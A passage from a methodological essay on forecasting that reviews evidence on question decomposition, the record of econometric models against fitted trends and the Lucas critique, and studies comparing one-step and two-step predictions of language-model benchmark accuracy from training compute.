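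The tests covered 12 annual series, including car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales and cigarette production, with 800 forecasts for one to ten years ahead. Splitting the series into parts reduced the median percentage error by more than half for the nine series that met the conditions fully or in part, and made little difference for the other three. The 800 forecasts overlap heavily, so the evidence is closer to 12 cases than to 800, but the reduction is still impressive.

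Splitting a series into parts does not automatically improve a forecast, even when the parts move in opposite directions. If driving grows by 3% a year and accidents per mile fall by 4%, total accidents fall by about 1.1% a year, and a curve fitted to the total will capture that decline as well as separate curves fitted to the parts. Splitting helps when the forecaster treats the parts differently, for example by expecting safety improvements to slow down while traffic keeps growing.

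### Averaging over conditions

Averaging tends to cancel errors, whereas multiplication can compound them. Suppose a forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, whether guessing a probability directly, assuming C happens, or assuming it doesn't. If C is equally likely to happen or not and the errors are unrelated, averaging the two conditional guesses reduces the error to about 7 points. An error in the probability of C adds some error back, and adds more when the two guesses are further apart. If P(C) is also off by 10 points, the total error is about 8 points when the guesses are 70% and 30%, but almost 11 points when they are 90% and 10%, which is worse than guessing directly.

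Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general formula for the random error in probabilities estimated by decomposition. Two later experiments supported the method. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students judged 32 general knowledge questions both directly and through a related event. Their averaged answers were more accurate and changed less when they repeated the questionnaire. Averaging reduced random error and moved probabilities that were too close to 0% or 100% away from those extremes.

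The benefit of breaking a question into conditions depends on how many the forecaster uses. Earlier analyses assumed that people would judge each condition equally well regardless of the number, which is sometimes mathematically impossible. For instance, the probabilities of 20 exclusive conditions average only 5%, so a forecaster can't keep underestimating each one by 10 points. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) allows the quality of judgements to vary with the number of conditions. Depending on how it varies, averaging over a small number of conditions never helps, always helps, or helps only when the number is close to the optimum.

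### Does multiplying probabilities give answers that are too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the method in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Prediction markets at that point gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

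Yudkowsky names three common mistakes, the most important of which is failing to update on earlier stages. Each probability should assume that every previous stage succeeded, and people find it hard to imagine how much that success would change their minds. If a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance, the chance of passing the first stage is 50%. A candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third and close to 90% after that. The probability of passing all six is about 27%, far above the 1.6% you get by using 50% for every stage.

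People also overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Avoiding extreme probabilities causes large errors when the probabilities of many stages are multiplied. Ten stages that each have a 95% chance give 60% overall, but a forecaster who puts each at 80% gets 11%. A forecaster can also deliberately make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

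As an extreme example, Yudkowsky cited the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death for later revival) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the probability for each step was already conditional on the earlier steps, and that no alternative route seemed likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine fully what one would believe after a series of surprises. An early version of the estimate had also included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, but Kaufman had corrected this before the dispute. He still recommends the method because working through the steps counteracts overly optimistic planning, and because marketers get fairly good estimates of how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step.

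The product rule is exact, so the dispute is about how well people estimate the probabilities they multiply. Direct guesses are also biased, because people often rate a combination of events as more likely than its least likely part, which is impossible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* adds that someone who wants an event to look likely can do the opposite and list many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so small overestimates for each route can raise the total a lot. Silver's forecast and Kaufman's estimate are only two examples and don't show which bias is usually larger.

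### How much evidence there is

Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which decomposition always improved accuracy. In the eight studies that measured the reduction in error, it averaged 35%. An average like this can hide questions on which decomposition makes estimates worse, as it did for most of the smaller quantities in the 1994 study.

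Tessier and Armstrong report a similar gain in their own forecasts of US hotel and motel sales, but theirs came from a better estimate of current sales. They forecast sales by estimating the current level and adding a predicted change. Each of their two tests compared forecasts that used the same model of change and differed only in the starting level. Averaging the government's preliminary figure with a model's estimate to set the starting level reduced the forecast error by 29% in one test and 45% in the other. Because both forecasts in each test split sales into level and change, the tests do not show whether splitting helped.

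*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum review by niplav, quotes a 2006 survey which found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The survey also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that accuracy can fall if the smaller judgements are less familiar than the original one, or if there are so many that people tire. Most of the positive results concern quantities or time series, and niplav objected that these are weak evidence about multiplying probabilities. A reader of the review's first version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, pointed out that people who break up a question also spend more time thinking about it, which is a problem for almost any such experiment.

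niplav (2024) later tested multiplied probabilities on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with 100 questions that were settled after its training data ended. Multiplying stage probabilities gave an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for direct estimates, where 0 would be perfect. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result. The comparison favoured decomposition, however, because the instructions for a direct estimate allowed GPT-4 to write only the number, while the other instructions had it work through the question first. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where only about 30% of yes-or-no questions end in yes, so a method that pushes probabilities down may also score well for that reason alone.

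Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a smaller benefit with newer models. When their AI forecasters researched sub-questions before giving a probability, their Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The improvement of about 6% includes the effect of the extra research on each question.

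### What carries over to compute chains

Decomposition helped people most with the kind of quantity that a compute chain like Epoch AI's is used to estimate. Few people could guess how many operations the largest training run of 2030 will use, a number with more than 25 digits, and their guesses would vary enormously. Spending and operations per dollar are easier to estimate because there are records of both. But a benchmark score is never an extreme number, and a time horizon of a few hours is a familiar length of time. By MacGregor and Armstrong's criterion, someone guessing next year's score from intuition would probably do better to guess it directly than to break it into parts.

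Some parts of the chain are no better known than the whole. The human judge's slowdown, which Epoch's staff had to guess, is about as uncertain as anything else in the forecast. Adding a part like this can make the answer worse, as with the Argentine immigrants. The objection to multiplying stages matters less here, because a product of quantities doesn't automatically shrink as a forecaster adds more of them. It would apply if the forecaster listed requirements instead, such as enough chips, power and data, and multiplied their probabilities.

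Most of the experiments concern people's unaided guesses, and much of the improvement from breaking questions into parts came from correcting their tendency to underestimate very large numbers. A regression on the logarithm of compute has no such tendency, since 10²⁵ is 25 on that scale. For fitted curves, the effect of an extra step depends on the size and correlation of the errors, as in the variance formula for two-step fits, and the experiments did not measure either.

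The forecasts by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum are a closer comparison because they extrapolated measured series. But one of their conditions usually fails for AI because spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic progress have all been increasing effective compute. Separating them should add little while that continues. It becomes more useful if one of them is about to level off, as spending eventually does in Epoch's model. The forecaster would still need to show, on held-out data, that the parts are easier to predict than the whole. That will be hardest for algorithmic progress, which researchers have to infer from compute and performance.

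## The record of economic forecasting: causal models against fitted trends

From the 1950s on, economists built models of whole national economies out of linked equations. One equation might predict consumption from income, another might predict investment from sales, and a computer solved them together to forecast output, prices and employment. These models resemble a structural chain but have many more links. The simple alternative was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values and so resembles a direct extrapolation. *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Diebold, 1997) describes the late 1950s and 1960s as the heyday of the large models. By the early 1970s, several economists had tested them against autoregressions.

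### The contests of 1972

*The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) compared seven models, which determined between 4 and 31 variables each. Cooper re-estimated all seven on the same data from 1949 to 1960 and used them to forecast each of the next 20 quarters one quarter ahead. He also fitted an autoregression for each variable on up to eight past quarters.

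Cooper gave the large models an advantage in this test by supplying the true values of the variables they take from outside, such as government spending, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even so, the autoregressions gave the best forecasts for 18 of the 33 variables in his summary. They were more accurate on most prices, interest rates, wages and employment, while the large models did better on real output, business investment and imports. The most successful large model, by Gary Fromm, gave the best forecasts for seven variables.

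The large models' 15 wins also overstate their usefulness, because each win went to whichever model happened to do best on that variable, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which one to use. On personal income, the best large model's mean squared error was about five times the autoregression's, and the worst model's was more than 500 times as large.

In the same year, Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, tested one large model against simple time-series models. Economists had worked on the large model since 1964, according to Backhouse and Cherrier (2019), in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*. The simple models again forecast better. Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, counted eight such comparisons, including Nelson's and Cooper's. Extrapolation did better in six, but none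 of the eight reported a statistically significant difference.

Armstrong also collected 16 comparisons of econometric forecasts with other methods, including extrapolation and expert judgement, in which forecasters used only information available at the time. The econometric forecasts were more accurate in six comparisons, equally accurate in three and less accurate in seven. Only one difference was statistically significant, and in that comparison the econometric forecast was less accurate. These results suggest that the methods were about equally accurate, and that the extra work of building a large model did little to improve forecasts. Yet 95% of the 21 econometricians Armstrong surveyed believed that their methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts.

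#### Objections to the contests

In a comment published with Cooper's paper, Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, objected that forecasting only one quarter ahead favours autoregressions. An autoregression starts from the latest true value, so its errors have little time to grow. Goldfeld compared average errors for real output, in billions of dollars, at longer horizons. The large model he used came from the US government's Office of Business Economics.

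| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 3.60 | 6.93 | 9.55 | 11.39 | 13.17 | 14.43 |
| Large model | 2.35 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.92 | 5.42 | 5.82 |

The autoregression's error grew fourfold over six quarters, and the large model's grew two and a half times. But the figures cover 1955 to 1966, and the builders of the large model published it in 1966. They had already seen most of the outcomes, so the table is weaker evidence than a test on later data would be.

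Goldfeld also complained that Cooper had re-estimated the models mechanically. In practice, forecasters adjust a model when its recent errors all go in one direction, and such adjustments reduced the government model's error one quarter ahead by about 25%.

Goldfeld also removed the equations for the stock market and currency from one large model and treated those variables as known. The mean squared error for real output over 1958–1968 fell from 12.2 to 9.9, as one would expect, but over 1963–1968 it rose from 9.6 to 12.4. In any forecast with several steps, correcting one step can make the final forecast worse if that step's error had been offsetting an error in another.

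#### Equations that did not stay the same

Cooper then tested whether the fitted relations had changed between the two periods. For each equation, he divided the sum of squared errors over the 20 forecast quarters by the mean squared error over the earlier period. If nothing had changed, the result should be about 20 and should exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time. For one model's consumer spending equation, it was 268. Most of the equations for consumption, business investment and financial variables failed the test, but those for inventories generally passed.

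An equation can fail this test because the economy changed or because the equation was wrong from the start. Cooper found no clear link between an equation's stability and the accuracy of its forecasts.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a reason to expect such equations to change. The argument has four steps:

1. The equations of an economic model describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
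2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen to incomes, prices and taxes.
3. What they can reasonably expect depends on the policy in force, so a change of policy will change their expectations.
4. People will therefore respond differently to the same circumstances under a new policy, and coefficients estimated under the old policy will no longer hold.

In symbols, the models had the form

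yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, θ stands for the fitted coefficients and e is a random shock. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed x and left θ alone. Lucas argued that θ is itself a function of the rule by which the government sets x.

Inflation and output are a simple example. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and every percentage point above that raises output by half a percent because firms mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. While inflation varies between 1% and 3%, an economist will find a reliable relation between inflation and output. An economist who extrapolated that relation would predict that raising inflation permanently to 6% would increase output by 2%. But once people expect 6%, firms no longer make the mistake and the gain disappears.

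#### How large the error can be

Lucas also calculated the effect of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the interest rate is 14%. Buying it and reselling it a year later costs the firm 100 × 1.14 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10% lowers both the purchase price and the resale value by a tenth, so the cost falls by 2.9 to 26.1.

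If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays 90, but next year the machine is worth 85 again because new buyers no longer get the credit. The cost is 90 × 1.14 − 85 = 17.6, a saving of 11.4. If investment responds in proportion to the cost, the temporary credit has almost four times the effect of the permanent one.

The difference is even larger when firms have learned to expect such credits, because they put off buying in the years without one. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average. By his formula, introducing it raises investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, or about 7 times as much if the credit returns almost every other year. These ratios assume that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat. An economist who estimated the effect from permanent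 tax changes would still badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

#### What the critique leaves standing

Lucas praised the large models' record in short-term forecasting and wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for such forecasting. Forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them and correcting for recent errors, which let them follow slow changes in the coefficients. These adjustments do not help predict the long-run effects of a policy, because small changes in the coefficients accumulate. If each coefficient drifts at random, uncertainty about it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, however accurate the model is for the next quarter.

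Lucas's critique applies to causal models as well as to fitted trends. The models he criticised had an equation for every major part of the economy, but the equations described behaviour under one set of policies. A causal model can answer a "what if" question only if its equations still hold when the input changes.

The argument does not determine how much the coefficients will move. Keynesian economists tested for such shifts after 1976 and generally looked for other causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Later estimates suggested that the Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates over the decades before 2005, yet statistical tests often found no break in simple models fitted to the US economy. Glenn Rudebusch showed in 2005 that these findings are compatible, because in plausible models with forward-looking households and firms, policy changes of the size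 the United States had experienced would move the fitted coefficients too little for the tests to detect.

The tax credit and Rudebusch's result are consistent. A temporary credit gives firms a strong reason to change when they buy, whereas a moderate change in how a central bank responds to inflation alters most people's plans much less. A forecaster has to judge how strongly the people in the model would react to each change.

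### Vector autoregressions

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, criticized another basis of the large models, the assumptions they used to separate causes from effects. These models had to assume that some variables influence one side of a market and not the other. For example, weather affects the supply of grain but has little effect on demand, so economists can use changes in the weather to measure how buyers respond to price. Sims argued that the large models needed far more assumptions of this kind than economic theory could justify, and called their claims "incredible".

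Expectations make the problem worse. American consumers who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up on coffee before the price rises, so the temperature in Brazil affects demand as well as supply.

Sims accepted that the large models gave useful forecasts. He argued that these did not depend on the doubtful assumptions, and proposed a simpler system, the vector autoregression. It predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables:

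yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here y is a list of variables, each A is a table of fitted coefficients, p is the number of past periods and u is the error. Sims estimated a system with six variables. With four past quarters of each, such a system has 24 coefficients in every equation and 144 in total, apart from constants. Each added variable means many more coefficients to estimate from the same data, so many forecasters use Bayesian versions, which pull the coefficients towards simple starting values unless the data contain strong evidence against those values.

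A vector autoregression has several variables but is still a reduced-form model. If spending and interest rates move unexpectedly in the same quarter, the fitted equations do not show which caused the other to move. Fuleky, in *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics*, describes how this identification problem returned as soon as economists wanted to use the systems to study the effects of policy. They could leave it unsolved when forecasting what would happen if policy continued as before. Diebold notes that many forecasts are unconditional in this way, and that the Lucas critique does not affect them.

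#### Trends that move

Until 1970, economists usually extended a trend by fitting a fixed line. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins then popularised models in which random shocks can shift a trend permanently. Suppose a series has risen by 14 points a year and now stands 6 points above its fitted line. A forecaster who trusts the line expects a rise of only 8 points next year, as the series returns to it. If the shock was permanent, the forecaster should expect a rise of 14 points from the current level. Models with permanent shocks also imply much more uncertainty over many years, because the shocks accumulate.

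Simple models of a single series lost the lead in accuracy they had in 1972. Zarnowitz and Braun compared several kinds of model with professional economists' survey forecasts since the late 1960s. The averaged survey forecasts were more accurate than a well-known large model for most variables and horizons, and usually more accurate than Bayesian vector autoregressions. The single-series models were generally the least accurate.

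### A new generation of causal models

Economists responded to Lucas by building models from the decisions of households and firms. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and firms plan ahead, and their behaviour is derived from their preferences and the available technology. A new policy changes what they expect and do, but it should leave preferences and technology unchanged. If those assumptions are right, the model can predict how behaviour will change.

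Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters estimated the best-known model of this kind in 2007 from seven series of US data, including output, inflation, wages and the interest rate. Its forecasts were competitive with those of Bayesian vector autoregressions on data not used to estimate it, so adding economic theory no longer meant giving up accuracy.

In later tests on the years 1992 to 2007, no method was best overall. For output growth, simple autoregressions tended to be more accurate at short horizons and the Smets–Wouters model at long ones. For inflation, the pattern was reversed. The ranking also changed over time, so a test that covers only a few years may favour a method that would do worse in the next few.

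#### Ranking well and forecasting badly

In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak examined how accurate the forecasts were in absolute terms. The DSGE model compared well with a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's staff, but all three forecast inflation and output growth very poorly.

A model can rank first and still explain little of the variation in growth. Suppose output growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that always predicting the average gives a typical error of 2 points. A model with a typical error of 1.9 points would rank ahead of rivals with errors of 2.0 and 2.1, but it would explain only about 10% of the variance in growth.

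Edge and Gürkaynak's data came from the Great Moderation, a period of unusually steady growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. They pointed out that a successful central bank makes inflation hard to forecast, because it counteracts any predictable rise or fall and leaves only unpredictable changes, so correct and incorrect models alike would forecast it poorly. They concluded that forecast accuracy in those years was a bad way to judge whether a model described the economy correctly.

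The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test. In 2013 Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide reviewed the record of DSGE forecasts and examined how well different versions would have forecast the recession. One version included credit markets and used data on the gap between interest rates for risky and safe borrowers. Its forecasts compared well with those professional economists made at the time. This supports the idea that a causal model can help when conditions change, if it includes the part of the economy where the change begins. However, they made the comparison after the crisis, when economists already knew that credit markets had been the problem.

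### Repeating a short forecast or fitting the long one

To forecast several periods ahead, economists must also choose between two methods. They can fit a model that predicts one period ahead and apply it repeatedly (an iterated forecast), or fit a separate relation between today's value and the value at the chosen horizon (a direct forecast).

If a variable's departure from its average shrinks to 80% of its size each quarter, 17% of it (0.8⁸) remains after eight quarters. A forecaster who estimates the quarterly figure as 90% will predict that 43% remains. The direct method avoids compounding this error by estimating the eight-quarter figure itself, but it has less data to work with. A record of 48 quarters contains 47 pairs of neighbouring quarters but only six separate stretches of eight quarters.

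In 2006 Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson compared iterated and direct forecasts on 170 monthly series for the US economy and found that iterated forecasts were usually more accurate. McCracken and McGillicuddy extended the comparison to conditional forecasts, which assume a path for one of the variables. Over similar years, they also found that iterated forecasts were typically a little better, though the improvements were significant only at longer horizons. During the Great Moderation, however, direct forecasts did much better relative to iterated ones, especially for variables measured in money terms.

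These results are evidence against the assumption that a forecast with more steps must be less accurate. They don't settle whether to use a structural chain or a direct extrapolation, because a chain joins different relations, whereas an iterated forecast repeats one. A forecast from the doubling time of AI time horizons is itself iterated, because it applies the same growth rate repeatedly.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

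The economic forecasting contests mostly covered small changes. Armstrong defined the short term as a period in which little changes, and noted that a national economy almost always changes by less than 10% a year. Training compute for leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so even a one-year forecast of AI capabilities can depend on extending a relation well beyond the range in which it has been observed. The success of autoregressions one quarter ahead is therefore weak evidence for direct extrapolation in AI.

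AI forecasters also have much less data than economic forecasters. Cooper had 48 quarters for fitting and 20 for testing, and economists today have several decades more. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index cover less than four years. A forecaster who wanted to estimate directly how scores change over two years would have fewer than two years of starting dates, all from the same period of rapid growth.

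The shortage of regime changes is a more serious problem for AI forecasting. Economists could check which equations failed after tax reforms, oil shocks and new approaches to monetary policy. Training compute for leading AI models has grown quickly since 2010 without a long interruption, so there is almost no record of what developers do when that growth slows. Spending and research staff have grown over the same period and algorithms have improved, which makes the effect of each hard to separate from that of compute.

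Edge and Gürkaynak's warning about rankings also applies to AI, but for the opposite reason. Inflation moved so little in the period they studied that every method looked bad. AI scores have risen so steeply that any method that predicts a rise will look good, so a fair test should measure how much a method improves on simply extending the recent trend.

The Lucas critique affects some links in an AI forecast more than others. If a government limited training compute, the loss of a given model trained in a given way would stay the same, since it does not depend on what anyone expects. But spending and research priorities are decisions that could change at once. As with the tax credit, companies that expected the limit to be temporary might postpone their largest training runs, while those that expected it to last might put more effort into efficient algorithms. In the second case, a rate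 of algorithmic progress fitted to past data would be wrong.

AI researchers have an important advantage over economists because they can test some of their causal claims by experiment. Nobody can run the US economy twice with different interest rates, which is why Sims found so many causal claims not credible. AI researchers can train a series of models that differ only in size and amount of data, and measure the effect on loss and accuracy. These experiments can test the links from compute to performance, but not the link from expected profits to how much compute companies will buy.

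## Controlled training runs: predicting accuracy in one step or two

Before training a large model, developers usually train several small ones with the same architecture and data mix and extrapolate from the results. Researchers have used such a series of runs, often called a ladder, to compare predicting accuracy directly from compute with predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss. Two detailed studies came to opposite conclusions.

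### The Llama 3 recipe

Meta described a two-step forecast in its 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of language models, and both studies tested versions of it. The recipe works as follows:

1. Train small models at several compute budgets, and find the model size that gives the lowest loss at each budget.
2. Measure each model's task loss, its loss on a benchmark's correct answers.
3. Fit a curve of task loss against training compute, and extend it to the budget of the planned model.
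4. Fit a logistic curve of accuracy against task loss, and use it to turn the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy.

Meta used the recipe for a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

The last step assumes that two models with the same loss will have about the same accuracy, however they reached that loss. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found some support for this. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text, or paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the models fell on one curve. However, the average can hide differences on individual benchmarks, and the researchers did not use the curve to forecast a larger model's accuracy.

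### The ladder study: two steps did better

Bhagia and colleagues changed the method to predict loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. Many developers now train a model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute used, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have different losses, but a curve based on compute alone predicts the same loss for both.

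The 16 small models combined four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The two target models were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the two-step forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The table splits the 7B model's errors by step. The third column shows the accuracy curve's error when the researchers gave it the model's true loss.

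| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss, 7B | Accuracy error from true loss, 7B (points) | Accuracy error from predicted loss, 7B (points) | The same for 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
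| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 3.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 4.7 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Bhagia and colleagues report errors under 2 points on the first four benchmarks for both models, except on HellaSwag for the 13B model, where the error was slightly over 2.

The errors from the two curves compounded on some benchmarks and offset each other on others. On ARC-Challenge, both curves were off in the same direction, and the final error was more than twice that of the accuracy curve alone. On PIQA and Social IQa, the final error was smaller than that of the accuracy curve alone. On CommonsenseQA, an 11.7% error in the loss had little effect on the predicted accuracy because accuracy there changes slowly with loss.

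The shape of the loss curve probably explains much of the prediction error on ARC-Challenge. The fitted formula gives the number of parameters an exponent of 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. An exponent that high implies little further benefit from models larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only about 0.05 more. The 7B model improved more than the formula predicted. A simpler curve of loss against compute alone cut the error in the 7B model's predicted loss on ARC-Challenge from 7.0% to 2.4%, though it increased the error on MMLU.

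Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text also helped on the two ARC benchmarks. It gave a lower average error over all eight benchmarks, roughly 2 points for the 7B model and 3 for the 13B. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer task loss because it predicted MMLU and HellaSwag better, and those two have by far the most questions and so the least random error. They also expect web-text loss to predict accuracy poorly on benchmarks about unusual subjects.

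Fluctuations in a small model's loss can give some warning of a bad forecast. The researchers measured how much their largest small model's loss on each benchmark fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Where it fluctuated more, the accuracy curve was usually further off for the 7B model, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks.

#### Two accounts of the one-step result

For comparison, Bhagia and colleagues merged the two curves into a single formula that gives accuracy directly from parameters and text:

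Accuracy = a/(1 + exp(−(A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E))) + b

The main text reports that the one-step formula had an average error above 30 points for both target models. According to the appendix, however, the formula did worse than the two-step method on only four of the eight benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa). It failed on CommonsenseQA, where the fitted curve did not change with model size.

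The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the one-step formula did at least as well on the other four benchmarks, its error on these four would have to average about 56 points to bring the overall average to 30. The 7B model scores between 49% and 74% on these four, so the formula would have to predict an average accuracy of about 5%, far below what guessing would achieve. The appendix's account, that one step was less reliable than two but did not fail everywhere, is more specific and more plausible.

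### The Apple study: one step did better

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient use of compute, they fitted

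−log(Q) = A/Cᵅ

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks the researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

The formula has only two constants but still produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute divides −log(Q) by about 1.6. A model that starts at 10% rises to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69% with each further tenfold increase, so the gains grow at first and later shrink.

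Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the formula with a more flexible one-step curve and with two versions of the two-step method, one using a straight line from task loss to accuracy and the other a logistic curve.

| Method | Mean relative error on larger models | Mean absolute error on larger models (points) | Root-mean-square error on the fitted models (points) |
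|---|---|---|---|
| One step, two constants | 2.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| One step, flexible curve | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two steps, logistic curve | 6.4% | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers describe these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but both one-step figures for relative error match the averages of just five multiple-choice benchmarks in their detailed results: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison with two-step fits seems to cover only these five similar benchmarks. Over all twelve benchmarks, the two-constant formula had a mean relative error of 4.7%. Its largest miss was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

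#### Did the errors compound?

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-step forecasts to compounding errors. They argue that the two-step fits often matched the training data better than the one-step fits, but that applying the accuracy curve then magnified small errors in the predicted loss. On average, however, both two-step fits matched the training data less closely than either one-step fit, as the last column of the table shows. The claim about better fit holds in some cases, such as ARC-Challenge, where the logistic two-step fit matched the training data better than the flexible one-step curve.

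This discrepancy matters because it changes the likely explanation. A method that fits small models well but large ones badly extrapolates poorly, whereas one that already misses the small models probably uses a curve of the wrong shape, and a better curve might fix it. Compounding cannot be the whole explanation, because a one-step fit also contains the scatter from both steps, as the error formula for two-step forecasts shows.

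The study's other results suggest that predicting the loss from compute added more error than converting the loss to accuracy. On the same five benchmarks, logistic curves from task loss to accuracy had a typical error of about 1 point when the researchers fitted them to measured losses, compared with 1.7 points for the full two-step fit.

#### Does it matter which loss a forecaster uses?

Krajewski and colleagues tried many intermediate variables, including loss on several kinds of text and the probability of the correct answer. Nearly all predicted accuracy well, and the researchers concluded that the choice of variable makes little difference.

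That conclusion probably holds only within a ladder. When compute causes almost all the differences between models, any quantity that improves steadily with compute will track accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead compared training settings, ranking models by loss and by average benchmark score. The two rankings had an agreement score of only 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents, but 93% when it was measured on benchmark data and related text. The 93% is somewhat inflated because the developers had chosen some of that text for its agreement with programming benchmarks.

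### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways that could each favour a different method.

In the ladder study, the two-step method fitted its accuracy curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, while the one-step formula could use only the 16 finished models. A checkpoint from halfway through a run differs from a finished model trained on half the text, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end. But it can still show what accuracy goes with a given loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives the same reason why data on the step from loss to accuracy takes little compute to collect. Without the checkpoints, the ladder study's two-step method might have lost much of its advantage.

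The one-step formulas also differed in how many constants the researchers had to estimate. The ladder study's formula has seven, which is a lot for 16 data points. Apple's main formula has two, and it assumes that accuracy starts at chance and approaches 100%. But the number of constants cannot fully explain Apple's result, because the flexible one-step curve has six and still forecast much better than the two-step fits.

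Apple's comparison also kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, so compute alone determined both a model's size and how much data it was trained on. The ladder study had to predict the effects of size and data separately. Its small models were trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 570 for the 7B target and 380 for the 13B target.

Krajewski and colleagues did extend their formula to varying amounts of text:

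−log(Q) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

They tested it on the largest models and those with the most text per parameter, none of which were used in the fit, and the average error was 1.8 points. A one-step forecast from parameters and text can evidently work when the forecaster has enough runs and few constants to estimate. The ladder study's shortage of data therefore probably caused much of the trouble with its one-step formula.

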